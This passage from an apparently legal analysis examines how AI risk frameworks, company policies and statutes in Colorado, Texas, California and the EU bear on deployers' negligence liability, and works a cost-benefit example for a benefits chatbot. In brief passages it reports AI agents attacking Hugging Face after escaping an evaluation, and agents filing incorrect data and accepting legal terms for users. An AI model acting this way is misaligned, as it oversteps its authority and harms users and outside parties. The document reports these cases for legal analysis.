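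The operational family is likely to be the most useful to the pharmacy's customer. She claims that the pharmacy should have passed her question to a pharmacist, and a standard on human review would directly address that. The two best-known frameworks are more general.

NIST divides its framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists numbered items under each. Its Generative AI Profile, published in 2024, adds suggested actions for systems that generate text and other content, and covers hallucination, which it calls "confabulation". ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines through which a company controls its use of AI. The table applies some of this to the pharmacy.

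| Item | What the pharmacy would do | What the item concerns |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, GOVERN 1.3 | Set up a procedure for deciding how much risk management the chatbot needs, given the risk the pharmacy will tolerate | Process |
| Generative AI Profile, GV-1.3-007 | Write a plan for shutting the chatbot down if its risks become unacceptable | Process |
| NIST framework, MEASURE 2.3 | Test the chatbot in conditions like those it will meet in use, and document the results | Measured performance, with no passing score |
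| ISO/IEC 42001 | Adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and have management review the system | Process |

None of these items limits how many answers about medicines may be wrong. NIST could hardly have set one limit for every use, since an error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation chatbot could be deadly in a pharmacy's. But this leaves the most important decision, how many errors to accept, to the deployer. GOVERN 1.3 bases the amount of risk management on "the organization's risk tolerance", whereas under negligence law harm to customers counts whether or not the organization is willing to tolerate it.

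In the earlier calculation, one answer in 10,000 was dangerously wrong, and a precaution would have prevented harm worth twice what the precaution cost. A pharmacy could measure that error rate, record it, declare it tolerable and arguably satisfy both NIST items. It would still be negligent under Hand's formula, and the jury would see from its records that it had known the error rate.

Following the frameworks can still lead a company to take the precaution. A pharmacy that tests realistic questions about drug interactions is more likely to notice dangerous answers, and one with a shutdown plan can act on them faster. Such a plan also puts little burden on a deployer, because the pharmacy can take down the chat window and show a telephone number instead. The jury should focus on what the tests found and how the pharmacy responded.

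An ISO certificate raises the same issue. Hurwitz and Lu point out that ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, not a measurable safety property, so litigants will argue about compliance through documents, audit trails and experts. They expect plaintiffs to reply that the company's governance process never dealt with the danger that hurt them. Their example is a youth companion app whose operator had made no arrangements for users who talked about harming themselves.

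Most of this guidance predates the wide use of agents. *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary* (Nair, 2026), an apparently machine-written article on the news site Forkast, reports that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and that the first guidance for particular sectors, such as health care and finance, would come no earlier than the fourth quarter of the year. The decision about the 1975 standard suggests that guidance published in late 2026 could not by itself prove what OpenAI should have known in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A plaintiff might still use it to show that a safer way of isolating agents had been feasible, if the method already existed at the time.

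### Do courts already use the NIST framework?

Some lawyers write as though the frameworks were already the legal standard. *AI Platform Risk Assessments* (2026), from the law firm Lowenstein, calls the NIST framework a "defensible structure" that is "quickly becoming the industry standard". Fryc goes further in his article's summary, writing that judges are "already using" the NIST framework and others like it to decide how much care the law requires, though in the body he writes only that courts "can" use them.

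The footnotes support the weaker claim. To show that industry standards help define reasonable care, Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a suit against a school district, and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a suit against a cruise line. Both predate the NIST framework and neither concerns AI. He cites only one AI case, *Garcia*, as an example of plaintiffs pursuing product liability. As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to have used the NIST framework to define reasonable care. The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou that considered whether an AI company had been careful compared its conduct with industry practice.

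Fryc also writes that following widely adopted standards "can prove dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI. That is hard to reconcile with the survey by Hurwitz and Lu, in which courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive. In Pennsylvania, a jury in a design-defect case would not hear about compliance at all. Fryc does note that a minority of states disregard industry standards in strict liability. According to Nair's headline, plaintiffs' lawyers already treat NIST's agent standards as binding, but the article names no suit over an agent. It relies on data-security litigation, where lawyers have cited NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework.

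Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, offer a fuller argument that voluntary standards "already carry legal force". They write about the laboratories that develop the most advanced models, and argue as follows:

- The tugboat case shows that courts require reasonable practice even where common practice falls short of it.
- The practices in the NIST framework are presumably reasonable, because NIST has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely.
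- Leading laboratories say that AI is risky and have ample resources, so most or all of the framework should apply to them. Several also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that mention it.
- The Generative AI Profile suggests a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and many laboratories do not appear to have one.

They conclude that many companies are already breaching a duty of care and that a company without such a plan would be liable for the damage that follows.

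The first step is sound, but the second is a problem because a practice can be reasonable without being the only reasonable one. Hand held the tugs liable after considering what a radio cost and what it would have done for the barges, not because a respected body had recommended radios. Each NIST item would need the same examination. NIST itself leaves organizations free to apply the framework "as best suits their needs". Kierans and colleagues accept that neither NIST document provides a clear template for governance and reporting at these laboratories, which makes it harder to say exactly when a laboratory has fallen short.

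A plaintiff must also show that the lack of a plan caused the harm. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June 2026 and decided that their evaluation did not need to stop. A plan that left the decision to the same people might have changed nothing, but one that required them to stop as soon as an agent reached the internet could have prevented the attack. The plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable laboratory would have adopted the stricter plan.

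Still, the halt plan is probably the best example Kierans and colleagues could have chosen. Writing one is a small burden compared with the harm a dangerous system might do, so a court could require it under Hand's formula even if NIST had never mentioned it. The profile would then help the plaintiff more modestly, as evidence that the idea was public and that experts thought it practical.

The frameworks could also gain legal force simply because lawyers keep recommending them. Hurwitz and Lu describe how this happened with X-rays. Courts began to admit X-ray images as evidence in 1897, two years after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, while many doctors still regarded them as a toy. Doctors soon advised one another to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves against lawsuits, and the practice became standard. If enough deployers adopt the NIST framework on the advice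 of firms like Lowenstein, a plaintiff will eventually be able to prove a custom of the kind Trimarco proved. X-rays are somewhat more clearly useful than the framework, though, since they show whether a bone is broken.

### When a company's own policies become evidence

A plaintiff may not need an outside framework if the company has written its own rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that injured people may cite a company's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care, or argue that they created a self-imposed duty. Och advises companies to be careful, even at this early stage, how they describe their commitment to best practices.

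Suppose the pharmacy's policy says that a pharmacist will review every chatbot answer about combining medicines within an hour, but no one has done so since the launch. The policy shows that the pharmacy knew of the danger and thought a review was practical. It also gives the customer a specific precaution to propose, which Walters lacked in his case against OpenAI. The policy also helps her show causation if a review within the hour would have reached her before she took the pills.

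Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat internal rules much as they treat industry standards. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court in Michigan treated an industry code and the company's own standards as relevant but not binding. The company's failure to comply with a federal permit had a stronger effect, contributing to a finding of negligence per se. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), Massachusetts' highest court accepted that a company's departure from its own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when the departure increases the risk.

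It is harder to argue that a policy creates a new legal duty. A plaintiff usually has to show that someone relied on the company's promise or that the company increased the danger. In a case against the seed company Syngenta over purely financial loss, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company had taken on a duty by undertaking to follow an industry policy. The pharmacy's customer could hardly have relied on a policy she had never seen. Her claim would be much stronger if the chat window had displayed "reviewed by our pharmacists". Such a notice could also expose the pharmacy to a deception claim, as could falsely advertising that it follows the NIST framework.

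Writing less down to avoid these risks would be a poor defense. A pharmacy with no policy on drug interactions would have to explain to a jury why it never considered them, and the customer could still propose the precaution herself. Hogan Lovells recommends that companies keep their policies realistic, match them to the level of risk and be able to show that staff follow them.

Courts can also reduce the problem by distinguishing a company's own policy from what reasonable care required. If the pharmacy's policy called for a review within an hour and its pharmacist took two, the pharmacy broke its own rule. But if reasonable care required only a review by the end of the day, the customer would have to prove some other failure.

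## What do statutes demand of deployers, and which give them a safe harbor?

A published framework is only evidence of reasonable care unless a statute gives it more weight. Several legislatures have written rules for companies that deploy AI, and some name the NIST framework. Few of the rules change what an injured customer must prove in court or what defenses the company can raise.

### Three ways a statute can affect a negligence case

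A statute can help the injured person through negligence per se, the rule that an unexcused violation of a safety statute is careless in itself. The jury therefore does not weigh the burden of the precaution against the risk. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights a New York statute required died in a collision with a car. The trial judge let the jurors decide whether driving without lights was careless. New York's highest court held that this was a mistake because the omission was negligence in itself.

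The statute must be meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. The claimant must also show that the violation caused her injury. In California, a violation creates only a rebuttable presumption of carelessness, and some states treat it only as evidence.

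These limits matter because many AI statutes require notices. Suppose the law required the pharmacy to tell customers they were talking to software, and the pharmacy didn't. The customer who took the dangerous combination of drugs would have to show that the law was meant to prevent bad medical advice, and that she would have ignored the answer if she had known it came from software.

Since 2018 Ohio has given a safe harbor to companies sued in tort over a data breach. A company whose security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, can raise that as a defense to the claim that poor security caused the breach, but it has to prove that it conformed. An immunity would protect the company more by ending the claim, while a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would leave the claimant free to prove otherwise.

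Preemption displaces the state claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the catheter through their most demanding review, and Congress had barred states from imposing different or additional requirements on such devices. The Supreme Court held that the patient's negligence and product claims would have imposed such requirements. Most medical devices that use AI reach the market by a quicker route, based on their similarity to an existing device, and the Court has been much less willing to find preemption for devices that took that route. A pharmacy's chatbot has usually had no federal review.

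### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. It required deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race or age. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

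Under the 2024 act, a deployer that met the act's other requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. A deployer that discovered and fixed its own violation also had a defense if it otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

Individuals had no right to sue under the act, so both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. The duty also covered only discrimination. The act would therefore have done little for the pharmacy's customer, though her lawyer might have used it as a legislature's account of what careful deployers do.

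Colorado's original statute never took effect. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
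| Notice before the system is used | Required | Required |
| After a decision that harms someone | The main reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | A description of the decision and the system's role, a chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Following a recognized framework | Part of a defense | No stated effect |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

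Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations about what he called its "complex compliance regime". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), he formed a working group to revise it, and industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also added pressure for change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the organizations most likely to use these systems, and left individuals unable to sue.

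EPIC's point about testing is the strongest. A job applicant learns from the new notice that the employer uses such software, but not whether the software discriminates. A test might have revealed that before anyone applied. The lack of private suits is a weaker argument against the repeal, since the 2024 act did not allow them either.

### What the replacement requires

The new act covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act therefore covers an employer that asks a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, but not an employee who uses it only to summarize applications for a human reader.

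Suppose the model ranks an applicant near the bottom and the employer turns her down. The employer must already have posted a clear notice that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played, and tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review. The employer must keep, for at least three years, records showing that it complied.

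The definition of "meaningful human review" is more demanding than the rest of the act. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. An employee who approves 300 rankings in an afternoon would not qualify. The act requires this review only on request and only where it is commercially reasonable, but a lawyer in an ordinary negligence case could use these criteria to test a company's claim that it kept a human in charge.

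Most customer chatbots fall outside the act. It excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, if nobody configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably qualify for this exclusion once the pharmacy adopted such a policy. Health care organizations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are also exempt from most of the act, except in employment decisions.

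The act provides no safe harbor. It states twice that compliance is no defense to violating other laws, and it preserves existing remedies, including product liability. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under existing law, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their conduct. The act voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, except where a developer's customer used the system in an unintended way.

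Public enforcement may be modest. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### The suit over the Colorado law

xAI sued in federal court in April 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado's attorney general and xAI then asked the judge together to put enforcement on hold. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the resulting order of 27 April a temporary restraining order, but it recorded an agreement and decided nothing about the constitution.

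The order also covers the replacement. As quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, it bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot because it removed the duty at the center of the suit.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The attorney general had published proposed rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. If the judge has not ruled by 1 January, deployers will owe duties that nobody can yet enforce, and the attorney general will not be able to later penalize violations from that period. The suspension does not affect other claims against a deployer, including negligence.

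### The Texas defense

Texas offers the kind of defense that Colorado dropped. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through testing or outside feedback. The same is true of a violation it discovers through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

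The defense works only against the state's attorney general, who alone enforces the act. If a Texan is hospitalized after the pharmacy's chatbot gives her a wrong answer, she will sue for negligence, and the pharmacy cannot use the act to have her claim dismissed. It can argue that the legislature appears to approve of the NIST profile, but the profile would still be only one piece of evidence among others.

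Even against the attorney general, the defense seldom matters to a company that was only careless, because the main prohibitions require intent. For example, a company that did not mean to encourage self-harm has not violated the prohibition on encouraging it. The defense is useful because it encourages companies to look for problems, since a company that finds its own violation is better off than one that waits for a complaint.

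Some bills would protect deployers from particular claims instead of rewarding them for following a framework. They include the federal AI LEAD Act and bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield deployers from product claims. Such a shield would help a business with a public chatbot, but it would do little for a doctor or an employer, who would still face a negligence claim.

### How California's immunity became a piece of evidence

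California's SB 813 originally proposed the most generous safe harbor. Under the March 2025 version, a private organization chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have brought immunity from civil suits over the harm they caused (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

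The bill stalled that year. Its backer, the organization Fathom, told Axios it would return with changes, including to the type of legal protection offered. The version California's legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that in a suit over AI harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

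If the pharmacy's chatbot had held a certificate when it approved the dangerous combination, the customer's claim would have failed under the first version, however careless the pharmacy had been. The second version would have helped the pharmacy only if it counted as a developer, and even then the customer could have won by proving that the pharmacy never tested the chatbot on drug interactions. Under the law as enacted, both sides would argue about what the audit covered, and the jury would decide.

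An audit therefore has roughly the same weight that compliance with a standard already had under the common law. The provision may still change strict product liability cases, where California courts usually exclude evidence of a company's care. A defendant could now argue that the legislature has made its audit relevant there too. A customer can also use an audit that warned of the problem as evidence against the company.

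The act is voluntary, and California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", the auditors it considers expert in assessing AI risk. Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result. The final text covers who may audit in much more detail than what makes a system safe. An earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field in which companies use AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Without that commission, courts may have to decide which standards an audit must follow to count as one "identified" under the act.

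### Companion chatbots and a statutory duty of care

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, gives injured people more than any of the other laws discussed here. It applies to companion chatbots, systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise be misled. It must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

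Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors. They must remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging sexual conduct.

A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. She does not need negligence per se, because the statute lets her sue directly. Lawyers may plead both, since a court that accepts negligence per se would also let her recover through an ordinary negligence suit. The Raines cannot use SB 243 this way, because their son died before it took effect.

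The statute requires a protocol, which is a weak point because an operator could post one on its website and still run a chatbot that does not follow it in long conversations. A plaintiff could argue that a document the software does not follow fails to meet the requirement. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular independent audits, which might have exposed such a gap, but legislators removed them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

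The pharmacy's chatbot is probably exempt, since SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI offers it for almost everything, but the lawsuits describe users who treated it as a confidant, and the statute's definition of a companion chatbot depends partly on what the system can do.

A broader California bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could result in a total ban on minors using such products. His concern was reasonable, because almost any language model can give a harmful answer to some prompt, and a company could be certain of complying only by excluding children.

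A codified duty of reasonable care would avoid that problem because liability would depend on how well the company managed the risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a federal duty of this kind for AI developers. It would mainly affect the first element of negligence, whether the company owed a duty. OpenAI could no longer argue, as it does about the Florida State University shooting, that it owed none, at least toward the people the statute named. A jury would still have to decide which precautions the duty required.

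### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the fullest statutory list of what deployers must do. Article 26 applies to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, education, emergency medical triage, and pricing life or health insurance. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
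- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps to make listed decisions about them.

Several of these duties resemble precautions that a negligence lawyer would propose. The duty to suspend is only a suggestion in the frameworks. The fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

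General-purpose models are hard to classify under this scheme. A model is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring. But an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to score applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with heavier testing and documentation duties. A pharmacy's chatbot that answers general questions is not on the high-risk list, but it could still fall under the act's rules for medical devices if the pharmacy intends it to guide treatment.

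Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

The AI Act gives injured people no general right to compensation, so their lawyers will have to invoke Article 26 through other laws. German law, for example, makes a person who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others liable for the resulting harm, which is close to negligence per se. German courts would have to decide whether Article 26 is such a statute. Under the new product liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume a defect. Until Article 26 applies on the postponed dates, a claimant can cite it only as a sign of what legislators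 thought sensible. A defendant would object, much as Trimarco's landlords did, that a rule which did not yet bind it is weak evidence of what it should have done.

### Where federal preemption stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws or negligence claims against deployers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to displace state AI laws, none of which became law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

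In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed the rules the statement was aimed at (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

EPIC is right that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order. Preemption requires a valid federal law, such as a statute or a regulation that Congress authorized. The task force can sue, and judges may strike down particular state statutes, but the order itself does not give a pharmacy a defense against an injured customer's lawsuit.

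Congress could give deployers a safe harbor. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for deployers and users.

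Negligence is generally applicable law, so the bill, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would not help the pharmacy. A laboratory that runs its own chatbot might argue that a verdict against it for failing to report incidents imposes a new obligation on a developer. The savings clause should defeat that argument in an ordinary negligence suit, but courts would have to decide how broadly the clause applies.

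The bill may change before a vote. Industry groups still want a single national set of rules, while Trahan proposed in November that federal law set only a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That makes a broad federal shield for AI companies less likely, though Trump could veto a bill that leaves the states too much room to regulate.

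## Which precautions would a court expect of a particular deployment?

Most deployers have to decide for themselves which safeguards to buy, because the frameworks set no passing scores and the statutes mostly require notices and records. If a user sues, the court will compare what an omitted safeguard would have cost with the harm it would have prevented.

### A worked example

Suppose a nonprofit runs a chatbot that helps people apply for public benefits, with the following illustrative figures. The chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, and 2% (20,000) include a question about eligibility. It gets 3% of those answers wrong, which misleads 600 people. One in ten of them acts on the error, for example by not applying, and each of those 60 people loses $800, or four months of benefits at $200 a month. The expected loss is 60 × $800 = $48,000 a year. Courts are wary of claims for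 purely financial losses, so the example assumes that these users can sue for negligent misrepresentation, as Jake Moffatt did.

The nonprofit is considering two precautions. A benefits expert could write standard passages about eligibility, which the chatbot would display instead of composing its own answers. Or staff could check every eligibility answer before the user sees it.

| | Approved text | Human review of all 20,000 answers |
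|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of the loss it prevents | 80% | 95% |
| Harm prevented if each person loses $800 | $38,400 | $45,600 |
| Harm prevented if each person loses $200,000 | $9,600,000 | $11,400,000 |
| Loss per person at which it pays for itself | $625 | About $1,750 |

Omitting the approved text is negligent under Learned Hand's formula, because the text would have cost $30,000 and prevented $38,400 of harm. The formula does not require human review, which would cost more than twice as much as the harm it would prevent. If each person instead lost $200,000, as someone with a serious medical injury might, the expected loss would be $12 million and the formula would require human review.

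A court should also consider how much each precaution would reduce the expected loss that remains after the others. Once the nonprofit has adopted the approved text, only $9,600 of expected loss remains, so a court applying the formula could not require a further precaution that costs more than that. In the medical version, $2.4 million remains, and human review would be worth its cost even if it caught only one in twenty of the remaining errors.

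### Limiting what the chatbot does

The nonprofit could avoid wrong answers about eligibility by not letting the chatbot answer questions about it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examines caseworkers who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. It suggests that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot for questions with serious consequences, such as eligibility.

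Test results lend this some support. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, updated in October 2026, scores models on SNAP scenarios against lists of points that experts expect in a good answer. The best model covered 76.9% of those points. Average scores by topic ranged from 41% for benefit denials to 86% for certification periods, but those two averages are based on only three and two questions, respectively. The topics with the most questions, income and work requirements, averaged 55% and 60%. These results are better evidence for caution about SNAP in general than for treating some topics as riskier than others.

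A ban would also deny correct answers to the 19,400 people a year who would have received them. Many would have to call a state office instead, and Vals AI reports that waits there routinely exceed an hour. Officials make mistakes too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

Limits on what the chatbot may do for the user are easier to justify. Propel's *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP* describes a small, informal test in which agents entered incorrect information on applications and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. A chatbot that explains the form but leaves the user to fill it in and submit it avoids both problems with little added burden.

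### Testing on the deployer's own questions

A model's general ranking is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol was third on the general index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, but 35th of 50 on Vals AI's benefits test.

The test's format also matters. Gosciak and colleagues evaluated a chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. On 89 questions, it scored 85% when it could choose from a list of answers and 76% when it had to write its own. Users of a public chatbot read written answers, so the nonprofit should have experts grade those.

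Both scores are far below the 97% in the example. If 15% of the eligibility answers were wrong, the expected loss would be $240,000, and human review would prevent $228,000 of it for $100,000. Review prevents more loss than it costs once the error rate passes about 6.6%. Nava's chatbot faced deliberately hard questions, so it may do better on everyday ones. But a nonprofit that has never measured its error rate cannot know whether it should pay for reviewers.

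### Is the choice of model a precaution?

When they can't answer a question correctly, some models are much more likely than others to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with 3,000 questions that test factual recall. It defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50% therefore gave wrong answers in half of those responses, not in half of all its responses.

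Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates from late October of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Converting the October rates into shares of all questions shows the tradeoff. (The accuracy for Opus 5.5 is worked out from its overall score.)

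| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | About 17% | About 17% |

Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Argon, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. For the nonprofit, a missing answer is usually less harmful than a wrong one, because the chatbot can pass the question to a person. Choosing a model can therefore be a precaution like any other. If changing models cut the chatbot's error rate from 3% to 1%, that would prevent $32,000 of harm a year.

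A plaintiff would still struggle to prove carelessness from these rates alone. On Vals AI's benefits test, where models could search the web and ask questions, Argon and Opus 5.5 scored about the same (69.8% and 70.6%). The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the test before the firm revised its questions. In late October, only selected customers could use either Gemini model, so most deployers could not have chosen them. The plaintiff would have a better case against a deployer that never compared the available models on its own questions.

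### Approved documents and follow-up questions

Fixed passages prevent a model from inventing rules, but the chatbot can still display the wrong passage or an outdated one. Having the model write its own answers from approved documents is more flexible but less certain to work, since specialist legal research tools that do this still hallucinate.

Vals AI measured how much access to outside information helped models answer SNAP questions. On average, models covered 28.2% of the expected points when they had to answer immediately without looking anything up, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with follow-up questions to the user, and 58.4% with both. Searching the web differs from consulting a set of approved documents, and Vals AI calls for research on how models perform with trusted official ones. It also found that models struggled with local procedures that agencies do not publish. An agency's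 internal manuals could supply these.

Eligibility depends on facts such as the user's state, household and income, so even an accurate passage can mislead someone if it does not apply to her. If the chatbot told a disabled applicant the rules for other adults without asking about disability, her lawyer could argue that asking would have been an easy precaution.

### Warnings

A warning costs so little that the formula will often require one. If it cost the nonprofit $1,000 a year, it would need to prevent just over 2% of the expected loss to justify that cost. Courts have sometimes treated warnings as evidence of care, but it is less clear whether warnings change what users do. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that warnings may also make people distrust correct answers.

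The style of an answer can weaken the effect of a general notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found mixed results in tests of chatbots on SNAP and Medicaid questions, and a risk that chatbots would give incorrect information in a confident tone.

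Helping users check an answer is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph of the rules is more likely to make checking that easy than a link to the whole manual.

### What human reviewers miss

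The example's least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers would prevent 95% of the loss. Gosciak and colleagues tested something close to it in a randomized experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. They asked each caseworker to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP without outside help. A control group worked alone. The others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

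The clearest results come from 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easy questions in this group, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from at least 75% to about 30%. The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

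If the nonprofit's reviewers corrected only 18.5% of the wrong answers, they would prevent about $8,900 of harm instead of $45,600. They might also introduce errors. Caseworkers given suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate still scored only about 76%, because they rejected many correct ones. Such reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected on questions this hard.

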